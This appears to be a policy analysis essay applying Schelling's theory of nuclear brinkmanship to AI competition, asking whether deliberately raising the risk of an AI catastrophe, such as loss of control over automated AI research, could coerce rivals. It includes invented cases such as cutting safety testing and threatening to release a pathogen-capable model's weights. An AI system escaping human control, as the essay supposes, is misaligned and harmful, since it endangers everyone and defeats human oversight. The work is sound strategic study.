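# Nuclear brinkmanship and AI competition: can the risk of AI catastrophe serve as leverage?

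## How nuclear brinkmanship turns shared danger into leverage

Brinkmanship is the practice of gaining an advantage in a dispute by deliberately raising a risk of disaster that both sides share and neither fully controls. The idea is most closely associated with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other with nuclear weapons but still had disputes over places such as Berlin and Cuba. Neither government wanted a nuclear war, but both took steps during crises that made one more likely. Strategists have spent decades explaining how a government could benefit from doing so.

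States and companies are racing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many researchers fear that the race could end in an AI catastrophe, meaning very large and widely shared harm, above all from a system that escapes human control. If the danger of nuclear war gave governments leverage over each other, the danger of an AI catastrophe might do the same for anyone willing to increase it. Leverage is the power to make a rival concede because it prefers conceding to the alternative. Whether AI danger could provide such leverage depends on how nuclear brinkmanship works, and its mechanism is much more specific than the everyday use of the word "brinkmanship" suggests.

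### The credibility problem

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, whereas defence means physically stopping the adversary. A state with no effective defence against nuclear weapons may still be able to deter an attack if it has a second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, recalls that strategists of the 1950s and early 1960s expected both superpowers to eventually have secure second-strike forces. Neither could then protect itself, so both would have to rely on deterrence.

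Under this condition, which strategists call mutual assured destruction, each state can make any war do more harm than the dispute is worth, so its threats ought to carry enormous weight. But a government that threatens a deliberate nuclear attack unless it gets its way in Berlin is threatening to bring about its own destruction, and its adversary knows this. Powell asks why the two arsenals do not cancel each other out.

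Threats that don't involve nuclear weapons face the same difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg analysed it in a 1959 lecture on coercion, later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, a victim can resist or comply, and a threatener can accept resistance or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt that it will happen. Ellsberg listed four ways around this doubt. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit that they lose if they back out, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or actually be so). These methods may work for a kidnapper or a trade union, but a government would find it much harder to use them to make a threat of national suicide believable, and it would have to do so again in every dispute.

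A government does not gain much either by declaring that it *may* retaliate, without promising to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) thought such a threat was usually weak. Someone who says "I may act" admits that they can still choose not to, so the opponent will try to guess what they will prefer when the moment comes. If the choice then is between mutual destruction and letting the matter go, the opponent will easily guess that they would let it go. If they do, they confirm the opponent's doubts about the threat.

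### Schelling's answer: a threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling saw an exception in threats of the form "I may or may not," which can work if the final decision is not entirely the threatener's to make. The threatener deliberately creates a situation in which war might break out through accident, false alarm, misjudgment or the act of a third party. Others need only believe that a government would choose to run a risk, as governments do all the time, rather than that it would choose its own destruction.

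His most everyday example is two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has reason to worry. The rocking has to put the boat in real danger, though, because just talking about drowning is still unconvincing.

Schelling's better-known image is of climbers roped together, which he sketched in 1960 and worked out in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Suppose one climber wants the other to give way on some point, and the only means of pressure is a fall that would kill them both. Schelling's brink is a curved slope with an irregular surface that gets steeper towards the chasm, so neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell exactly how much each further step adds to the chance of slipping. A climber who walks down it puts both lives at risk without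 ever deciding to fall, and the other can stop this by giving way. Threatening to jump would achieve nothing. Standing near a sharp edge with firm footing would achieve little, because a person is safe there until they decide to step off.

Schelling therefore defines brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war", where the party creating the risk does not completely control it. This excludes much of what newspapers call brinkmanship, such as a menacing speech by a leader who keeps control of every decision.

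*Arms and Influence* also uses a modified game of chess to show what difference chance makes. Schelling adds a fourth result, "disaster", to the usual win, loss and draw. It is worse for both players than losing. In the first version of the game, disaster happens as soon as White's knight and Black's queen are both across the centre line of the board. The player who crosses first has an advantage, because the other can then cross only by choosing disaster for both, and will not do so. Disaster is certain if both cross, so as long as both players understand the rules, neither runs any risk.

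In the second version, the referee rolls a die whenever both pieces are across the line. A one brings disaster. On any other number play continues, and the referee rolls again if both pieces are still across after the next move. Black can now follow White over the line, because crossing brings a one-in-six chance of disaster per roll instead of certain disaster. White can no longer count on Black staying back, and has to decide whether to stay. The chance that disaster has struck is about 17% after one roll, 31% after two, 42% after three (1 − (5/6)³) and 52% after four. Either player can stop the rolling by moving back, so the contest is now over who will tolerate the risk longer, which has little to do with skill at chess.

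### Why a small risk can do more than a large one

The die also lets a country limit the size of its threat. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), who set out the theory in order to model the Cuban missile crisis, point out that a successful threat never has to be carried out, so its size would not matter if nothing could go wrong. But the threat might fail, or the threatened action might happen by accident, so a sensible strategist threatens no more than is needed. Because nuclear war itself cannot be scaled down, the strategist makes the threat smaller by lowering the probability of war.

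Schelling had made a similar argument about limited war. A government that threatens certain all-out war and misjudges its opponent must either go through with the war or lose its credibility. If it instead threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, it still has a 95 percent chance of avoiding that war. Smaller risks frighten less, however, and Schelling granted that a government could make its threat so safe that it no longer impressed anyone.

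The case for small risks gets stronger when a government wants to make its adversary *do* something, which Schelling calls compelling, rather than deter it from acting. A deterrent threat need not be carried out if the adversary does nothing, but a compelling threat often has to start hurting immediately and continue until the adversary complies. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if a particular number comes up. The owner shows the adversary that the box will keep running until the adversary meets the demand, and that the owner cannot switch it off. Both sides are exposed from the first day, and even a willing adversary needs time to comply, so a high daily chance of war might destroy everybody before the adversary could concede, while a low one gives the pressure time to work. Schelling loosely compares a 1% weekly risk of an enormous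 disaster to a steady weekly loss of 1% of what the disaster would destroy.

Such threats also remain credible after being defied without disaster. A firm promise of retaliation becomes less credible if a government defies it and no retaliation follows. But someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned very little about whether the game is safe, and Schelling thought Moscow had no more reason to be reassured by a crisis that happened to end without war.

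### The steps between war and surrender

In real crises, governments can take limited actions, such as mobilising forces, blockading a port, sending troops down a disputed road or fighting a small war, any of which might lead to something worse. Powell's account centres on these actions. If a government could choose only between all-out nuclear war and surrender, it would presumably surrender whenever the adversary stood firm. With limited actions available, it can instead accept a somewhat greater risk that events will get out of hand and wait to see whether the adversary finds the situation too dangerous. The adversary can then quit or hold out a little longer. The two sides keep raising the risk until one backs down or the situation runs out of control.

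On this view, a limited military action puts pressure on an adversary through both direct damage, in casualties, money, territory or prestige, and the added risk of general war. Schelling thought that people overlooked the added risk. He described the Western forces in Europe as a graduated series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of an explosion rising as an attacker moved from one wire to the next. So a government may gain from threatening a limited war that it does not expect to win, because the risk of general war might deter an attack that its troops could not stop.

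Even cautious leaders can practise brinkmanship. Richard Betts, in a study of nuclear crises, described the strategy as one of maximising risk, and some historians have taken the caution of statesmen in crises as evidence against the theory. Powell replies that this misunderstands the theory. The risk is real and falls on everyone, so nobody adds to it gladly. Brinkmanship requires only that leaders who are very reluctant to go on are, for a while, even more reluctant to back down.

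A more serious gap in the theory is that, in its standard form, conventional military strength has almost no effect on the outcome. Powell himself came to think this assumption did not fit some actual crises, and in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) he added a trade-off between power and risk, in which using more force also tends to raise the chance of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) starts from the same dilemma but gives force a larger role. It argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary partly by having a conventional option that would succeed militarily while staying below the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. Such a challenger relies less on the threat of shared disaster and more on its ability to take what it wants. Many actual crises probably involved both.

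### How much risk is worth running

Simple arithmetic shows when a player should stand firm. Suppose that standing firm ends either in winning, which is worth *w*, or in disaster, which is worth *d*. Yielding is worth *s*. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if the player stands firm. The average payoff from standing firm is then (1 − *p*)*w* + *pd*, and this is better than yielding as long as

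*p* < (*w* − *s*) / (*w* − *d*).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which standing firm is still better than yielding. The numerator is what the player gains by winning instead of yielding, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between winning and disaster. With *w* = 10, *s* = 0 and *d* = −990, the critical risk is 10/1,000, or 1%. Schelling reached an equivalent result in an earlier chapter of the 1960 book, where he worked out how likely a randomised punishment must be to change an opponent's choice. If the opponent gains 1 from defiance that goes unpunished and loses *X* from defiance that is punished, the probability of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + *X*), which is also 1% when *X* is 99.

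Small changes in the stakes can change the critical risk considerably. A second player might place the same values on winning and disaster but lose an ally by yielding, an outcome worth −20. That player's critical risk is 30/1,000, or 3%. If both know that the dispute will involve a 2% chance of disaster, the first should yield and the second should not, although they fear the disaster equally. A worse disaster lowers the critical risk. With *d* at −9,990, the first player's drops to 0.1%. Powell describes the same relationships in terms of "resolve", the maximum risk that a state will run to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and with how much the state would lose by giving in, and it falls as the possible catastrophe gets worse. He uses differences in resolve to explain why two arsenals do not cancel each other out.

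The formula makes three assumptions. First, the probability *p* covers only the risk still to come, since danger the player has already survived should not affect the choice. In the chess game, a player with a critical risk of 20% can therefore reasonably sit through one more roll if the opponent is sure to retreat after it, however many rolls have gone before. Two more rolls would be too many, because together they carry a 31% risk. Second, the formula assumes that standing firm wins whenever it does not end in disaster. If there is an even chance that the player will have to give in later anyway, standing firm is worth only 5 on average when disaster does not occur, and the critical risk in the first example falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Third, it assumes that a player who yields faces no further risk.

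In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used "critical risk" in a different sense, to mean the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between launching a nuclear attack and waiting. If American forces were easy to destroy on the ground, striking first would look so much better than striking second that even a moderate suspicion might lead Soviet leaders to attack, and an ambiguous radar warning could set off a war. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos raised that threshold probability. This matters for brinkmanship because a step meant to frighten a vulnerable opponent into a concession could frighten it into an attack instead. Secure second-strike forces on both sides create the credibility problem, but they also make brinkmanship less dangerous.

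Critical risks do not forecast who will win. If both governments knew which of them was more resolute, there would be no crisis, because the less resolute one would back down at once rather than run a risk for nothing. Powell argues that crises happen because each side is uncertain about the other and both may think themselves the more determined. In the model in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987), this uncertainty means that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, contrary to what many earlier analysts had concluded. Some states in the model also become *more* likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute.

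### The Cuban missile crisis

The standard case is the crisis of October 1962, after the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade of the island. The blockade could not remove missiles that had already arrived, but it put American warships in the path of Soviet vessels while both countries' nuclear forces were on alert, and it left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to turn his ships around. Athenarium's *Brinkmanship and the manipulation of shared risk* recounts that both governments eventually drew back, with the Soviet Union withdrawing its missiles from Cuba and the United States withdrawing its own from Turkey. The outcome was therefore partly a trade. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded from the records that leading officials believed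 nuclear war could come without either side coolly deciding on it, accepted some risk of this, and consciously manipulated the risk to affect Soviet choices. Dixit and colleagues fitted a model to the crisis, and their results suggest that it came very close to the brink, although historians' evidence has to count for more than a model in judging how far events could have escaped the two leaders.

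### What brinkmanship requires

Schelling's examples share features from which one can reconstruct six conditions that a danger must meet before anyone can use it as leverage. He never listed such conditions himself, so the wording and the division into six are an interpretation of his argument.

1. **The disaster would hit both sides.** If it would hit only the target, the threatener could carry out an ordinary threat and would not need chance to make it believable. If it would hit only the threatener, the target could sit and watch. The two need not suffer equally, as the critical-risk formula allows each its own value for disaster, but the target has to have enough to lose.

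2. **Both sides recognise the risk.** A climber who thinks the slope is level ground will not give way because of it. Recognition does not come from announcements, either. Schelling remarks that a government cannot just tell its enemy that yesterday it was 2% ready for all-out war and today it is 7%. It has to act in ways that leave everyone less sure that they can keep the conflict under control. He does allow that a government may frighten an adversary with a risk it has not itself noticed. That would be pressure without brinkmanship, which is deliberate.

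3. **The risk is partly outside anyone's control.** If the threatener decides whether disaster happens, the credibility problem returns in full. For Schelling the necessary uncertainty came largely from the way governments work in a crisis, with incomplete evidence, delegated authority and decisions that depend on who happens to be present.

4. **The players can raise and lower the risk in steps.** Without steps there is only the cliff edge, and no way to apply a little pressure and see what happens. Schelling's own position on lowering the risk was more complicated than the word "steps" implies. He preferred the threatener to create the danger by moves that it could not take back, so that only the target's withdrawal would calm things down. A threatener who can easily retreat gives the target a reason to wait, and the two end up in a contest of nerves. What he could not do without was some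 way for the target to bring the risk down.

5. **Yielding removes the danger.** The target concedes because conceding is safer. In one of Schelling's examples, a European country with a small nuclear force sends a missile a day over the Soviet Union to make it leave Hungary, and the sooner the Soviet troops go, the sooner the risk of war from this cause ends or at least diminishes. He makes the general point near the start of the book: a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise *not* to destroy an adversary that complies. A player who expects disaster either way has no reason to give anything up.

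6. **The target knows what the threatener demands and is able to do it.** Soviet leaders in Schelling's example know that they must leave Hungary, and they command the troops who would have to go. He was aware that this is not always so. An adversary's advance may have gathered too much momentum to stop, or allies it does not fully control may be doing the advancing. The target also has to be able to comply quickly, before the accumulated risk becomes more than either side meant to run.

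## What using AI catastrophe risk as leverage would mean

In AI competition, brinkmanship would mean that a player deliberately raises the risk of an AI catastrophe, or threatens to do so, to win a concession from a rival. This can be called AI risk manipulation. The player could be a government or a company. The concession could involve AI, such as slowing down research, or something unrelated, such as ending a trade embargo.

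The definition excludes a company that raises the risk through carelessness and a player that raises it on purpose but asks for nothing. It also requires that the rival fear the AI catastrophe itself. Several other dangers in AI competition look similar but fail to meet one of these conditions.

### Racing, sabotage and war

A state or company may accept a risk of catastrophe because it wants to win. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes hypothetical military leaders who estimate that giving their weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI. It argues that rational actors might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. If autonomy wins the war whenever it does not end in extinction, these leaders would prefer the gamble as long as they consider extinction less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. This calculation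 does not depend on whether the enemy also fears extinction.

Companies make similar choices with less at stake. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. They do this to save time and would still benefit if the skipped precautions proved unnecessary, whereas a player using the risk as leverage would lose its means of pressure. One player could take risks for both reasons, for instance by automating its research in order to win while telling its rival that a treaty would make it stop.

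Threats of sabotage rely on a different harm from AI catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to disable a rival's bid for AI dominance. The rival would fear losing its project, and the attacker would decide whether to disable it.

Disputes about AI could also lead to conventional or nuclear war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would see a competitor's superintelligence project as a threat to their existence that required military intervention. It treats losing control of superintelligence as a separate danger. A government that puts its nuclear forces on alert to stop such a project is practising traditional nuclear brinkmanship over AI, as states once did over Berlin.

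The distinction is harder to see when AI is part of the nuclear threat. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to attack NATO countries such as the United Kingdom with nuclear weapons if they come to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. This is some evidence that a government can gain leverage by giving up control, although people may behave differently in a survey than in a crisis. But the respondents feared a nuclear attack, not an AI catastrophe. The automation also made punishment more certain if the target resisted, which is closer to Ellsberg's first method, binding oneself irrevocably, than to rocking Schelling's boat.

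### Three invented cases

Suppose the state with the most advanced AI announces that it will hand its AI research over to AI systems in three months unless its rival signs a treaty limiting the size of data centres and admits inspectors. The risk is that automated AI research produces systems that nobody can correct or stop. If the rival complies, the leading state keeps people in charge of its research.

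This seems to fit the definition, but the rival might instead be afraid of falling behind, since automated research could also put the leading state far ahead. Suppose signing is worth 0 to the rival, falling hopelessly behind is worth −20, and an AI catastrophe is worth −990. If automation has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise leaves the rival hopelessly behind, refusing is worth −39.4 on average. Without any danger of catastrophe, refusing would still be worth −20, so the rival would sign anyway. But if signing were worth −30, the rival would refuse if it feared only falling behind, and sign if it also feared catastrophe. To tell whether AI danger is providing the leverage, one therefore has to ask what the rival would do if it were sure that the new systems would stay under control.

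In the second case, a company says that it will cut its safety testing from three months to two weeks unless its competitors each delay their next model by six months. If every competitor complies, the company keeps its current tests. The risk is that, with shorter tests, the company builds and uses a system with dangerous tendencies that proper testing would have caught. Threatening more danger in order to get less is odd, but a company that expected a long and reckless race might think a short period of extra risk worth it.

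Its competitors would have reasons to ignore the threat, though. Cutting tests saves money and time, so they might think the company had wanted to do it anyway. Poor testing would also most likely lead to a bad product, which would hurt the company and its customers and might even help its competitors. Brundage describes consequences of corner-cutting that range from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures, and only the worst of these would be a shared disaster. The threat counts as AI risk manipulation if the competitors think the untested system could do enormous harm to them too.

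The third case involves a weak state that has obtained a model capable of helping people design deadly pathogens. It threatens to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, unless richer countries lift their sanctions. The risk is that someone uses the model for mass killing. The state decides whether to publish but cannot control what strangers do afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it obvious that if advanced AI let individuals everywhere make and release such pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. The state's own population could also catch the resulting disease.

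This is the closest of the three to ordinary blackmail, except that the state cannot punish one target as an example to the others. *extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, considers an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter can burn down that target's shop, and the other nineteen learn to pay. Publishing a dangerous model would endanger all twenty at once, and the state could not threaten to publish it again. The post also argues that a single target facing many possible extorters has good reason to resist, even if it suffers greatly for it, because paying one encourages the rest. A superpower would be in this position if several weak states had dangerous models.

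### The argument that it could work

Anyone who thinks AI danger can provide leverage must believe that AI competition can meet all six conditions for brinkmanship. For the leading state and its treaty, the argument would go as follows.

1. An AI catastrophe would hit both states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a future in which "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". A system that had escaped human control would have no reason to spare the country that built it or its rival.

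2. Both governments recognise the risk. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that after the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a US-Chinese dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xi said during the visit that AI must stay under human control. The two governments do not need to be right about the danger for it to affect them. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is really arriving or what it will really do.

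3. The risk is partly outside the leading state's control. The state chooses whether to automate its research, but it cannot choose whether the resulting systems will obey. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the risk of losing control is greatest when capabilities grow extremely fast, and superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only in that situation.

4. The leading state can raise and lower the risk in steps. It might automate a tenth of its research, then a quarter, and remove human reviewers from one stage at a time. Until something has gone badly wrong, it can put them back.

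5. Signing removes the danger. If the leading state keeps people in charge of its research once the treaty is in force, a rival that signs will be safer than one that refuses.

6. The rival knows what the leading state demands and is able to do it. A treaty is a written text, and a government can sign it and open its data centres to inspectors.

If all six premises hold, the rival should sign whenever the danger it would face by refusing exceeds its critical risk. The leading state would face the same danger, so unless it prefers running that risk to dropping its demand, the rival can safely ignore the demand.

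The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The first and third have the most support from researchers who worry about loss of control. The others depend much more on the details of the case. The weak state, for example, has trouble meeting the fourth premise because it either publishes the weights or does not. The company has trouble meeting the sixth because no single competitor can give it what it wants.

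### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody appears to have publicly used the risk of an AI catastrophe as leverage so far. The prominent AI disputes of 2025 and 2026 include no clear case of a player increasing that risk, or threatening to, to win a concession. Someone may have made such a threat privately.

China came closest to using the risk of AI catastrophe as leverage in August 2026, shortly before planned talks with the United States on AI. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which often signals official thinking, set conditions for the talks. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account wanted the United States to first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Both the demand and what compliance would involve were clear. But the account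 threatened only to withhold serious talks. Going without them arguably leaves the world in more danger, but China would not have created that danger, and the reported conditions did not rely on American fear of it.

Some observers did worry that safety would become part of the bargaining. Before the summit, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips" and wanted the talks kept apart from the economic contest between the two countries. A government could use safety as a bargaining chip without raising any risk. It could make an ordinary, though alarming, trade by offering to cooperate on safety in return for something else, such as better access to computer chips.

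AI companies have used the danger to argue for restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because of the risk of losing control of AI systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race, which gives its competitors some reason to be suspicious. Even if this call was self-interested, it was still only a warning. Anthropic would have resembled the company in the second invented case if it had promised to cut its own safety testing until the others slowed down.

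Governments responded much more coldly. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Trump denounced attempts to constrain AI as a conspiracy that would benefit only China, according to Lee. Lim (2026) explains in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards. So a government that tried to use AI danger as leverage would face people who already suspect that talk of the danger is a trick. That weakens the second premise, whatever the two leaders agreed at their summit.

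### The dispute over nuclear analogies

With no real case to study, the argument relies heavily on a comparison with nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about how useful such comparisons are. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation. She lists the usual objections: AI is a general-purpose technology that exists largely as software, private companies dominate its development, it changes quickly and unpredictably, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* relies mainly on the first objection and calls policy based on the analogy "conceptually flawed".

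Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the things compared are quite different. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that will not work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A rival might well see the leading state's treaty on data centres the same way, however frightened it was of AI. Hatz's sample probably favours the analogy, since she left out works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. The strategic works she describes also deal with deterrence, races and non-proliferation rather than brinkmanship, so her defence supports borrowing Schelling's concepts but does not show that they fit AI competition.

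Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, although she finds some value in them. They draw attention to how much power one person can hold, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of a leading AI company can similarly make a decision that endangers millions. But nuclear weapons kill directly, whereas Gibbons expects the harm from a released model to come later, when other people use it maliciously. This difference matters most for the weak state's threat, which depends entirely on what those people do. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, is more sympathetic to the comparison and sees lessons for AI in Cold War thinking. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, take a middle position and argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than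 building international frameworks.

Fearon's chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", mainly argues that nuclear weapons will remain important, although its title may suggest a defence of the analogy. He doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block every means of delivering a bomb. He expects conflicts between nuclear powers to remain contests of resolve, which he calls auctions, and AGI to give a state only limited leverage over another nuclear power.

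This counts against leverage from being ahead in AI, but it leaves open whether a shared AI catastrophe could provide any. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security as agents in their own right, but his argument suggests two problems for anyone trying to manipulate that risk. First, a nuclear-armed target could respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, shifting the contest to that risk. Second, Fearon argues that if people imagine AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course is to try to destroy all work on it immediately, by force if necessary. A player that made the danger sound limitless might therefore provoke an attack rather than win a concession.

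Schelling's theory relies on a disaster that nobody chooses, and in this respect AI may fit it better than nuclear weapons do. Developers would almost certainly not choose to lose control of an AI system. By contrast, Mueller says in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If he is right, nuclear brinkmanship depends on a kind of accident that has rarely or never happened, although leaders in a crisis may still fear it.

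In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) objects to historical analogies for a different reason. He thinks people find them comforting because they already know how the story ended, and he gives the nuclear arms race as one example. The same objection applies to the Cuban missile crisis, since everyone who studies it knows that both governments drew back in time.

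## Whether backing down removes the danger

The Cuban missile crisis became much less dangerous once the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. Both countries could still destroy each other, and a later dispute might have led to war, but the missiles in Cuba were no longer a reason to fight. The danger had come from both governments refusing to give way, so it was enough for one of them to back down.

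A player that drops out of an AI race does not get the same protection. If its rival carries on and loses control of a powerful system, the catastrophe will reach both of them. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven in Belgium, points out that a nuclear warhead does its main harm to the adversary, so the danger to its owner comes from the adversary's response. With an uncontrolled superintelligence, the danger comes from the system itself.

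*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that the physicists who built the first atomic bomb briefly feared an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and end life on earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the work went on when calculations put the chance slightly lower. Even if the fear had been justified, stopping the American project would not have protected Americans unless Germany had stopped too.

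### Adding residual risk to the formula

The critical-risk formula assumed that a player who yields faces no further danger. Let *r* be the residual risk, the chance of disaster that remains after the player has backed down. Yielding is then worth (1 − *r*)*s* + *rd* on average, while standing firm is still worth (1 − *p*)*w* + *pd*. The player should stand firm as long as

*p* < *r* + (1 − *r*)(*w* − *s*) / (*w* − *d*).

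With the earlier numbers (*w* = 10, *s* = 0 and *d* = −990), a residual risk of 5% raises the critical risk from 1% to 5.95% (5% plus 95% of 1%).

The player cannot avoid the 5% and accepts only 0.95 percentage points of additional risk, so it has not become more willing to take risks. A threat therefore provides leverage only to the extent that yielding would reduce the danger. If disaster is 30% likely whatever the player does, conceding makes the player no safer, and even that large a danger provides no leverage.

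In the earlier example of the leading state and its treaty, the rival might face a 5% chance of catastrophe even after signing, because the leading state would continue its research under human supervision and other countries have projects of their own. If automating the research would raise the total to 5.5%, the rival should refuse to sign, even though 5.5% is more than five times the risk it would accept to avoid signing if signing made it completely safe. If automation would raise the total to 7%, it should sign. To gain leverage, the leading state therefore has to add danger beyond what would remain after the rival signs, and it has to bear that added danger too.

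Backing down could even increase the danger. A careful developer that drops out while a careless one continues may face a higher risk than before, so that *r* is greater than *p*. In that case, the worse the possible disaster, the more reason the careful developer has to stay in the race.

### Tan's model: when fear of ruin cancels out

At the opposite extreme from a nuclear crisis, backing down would remove no danger at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses this case in a paper that first appeared in December 2025. Two players race to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and creates value *V*, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share *S*. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The average payoffs are:

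- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds what Tan calls the preemption threshold, *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], which does not depend on *D*.

A second threshold, the survival threshold, marks where deploying becomes worthwhile in its own right, with an average payoff to the leader above zero. It equals [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π], and it does rise with *D*. Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs 1 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

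| | *D* = 10 | *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Survival threshold | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Leader's payoff if *V* = 3 | −0.6 | −18.6 |
| Follower's payoff if *V* = 3 | −2 | −20 |

When *V* is 3, both players expect to lose from deployment, but the leader expects to lose 1.4 less than the follower, whether the catastrophe's harm is 10 or 100. So each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't slow the players down, and it increases the region's width from 2.5 to 25.

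The paper contains two slips here, neither of which affects this result. It gives the region's width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as *D* rises. The correct width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. The paper also states that the region exists only if *D* is large enough relative to *V*. When *S* is 0, that condition shows whether a particular *V* lies below the survival threshold. The region itself exists for every *D* above zero, as long as the AGI is not perfectly safe.

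The losses from a catastrophe cancel out as long as it is equally likely whoever deploys. Tan also assumes that it would be equally bad for both players, but this is unnecessary because each player compares its own loss if it leads with its own loss if it follows. In the critical-risk formula, equal likelihood means that *p* equals *r*, so a player that gains anything by winning should always stand firm.

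Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff in which a government considers a first strike, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. A government that holds back keeps the peace, so waiting is worth about zero instead of −(1 − π)*D*. To justify attacking, the prize must be at least [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π, which rises with the cost of nuclear war. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be at least 26.25 when the strike has an 80% chance of success. If the enemy has a secure second strike and the chance of success is only 1%, it must be at least 10,000. In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan concludes that in the AI race mutually assured destruction "is merely a baseline condition".

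This comparison does not quite fit brinkmanship, because Tan's nuclear government is deciding whether to attack deliberately, whereas governments in Schelling's crises fear a war that neither would choose. But a government in either situation can make itself safer by its own decision, by not striking in the first case or giving way in the second, while the players in Tan's AI race cannot.

### Believing oneself the safer developer

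The model becomes more alarming when players disagree about who is safer. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first now has the extra benefit of preventing a more dangerous deployment, worth *D* × (0.8 − 0.7). Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With *S* = 0, the preemption threshold becomes

[*I* − *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)] / π<sub>self</sub>.

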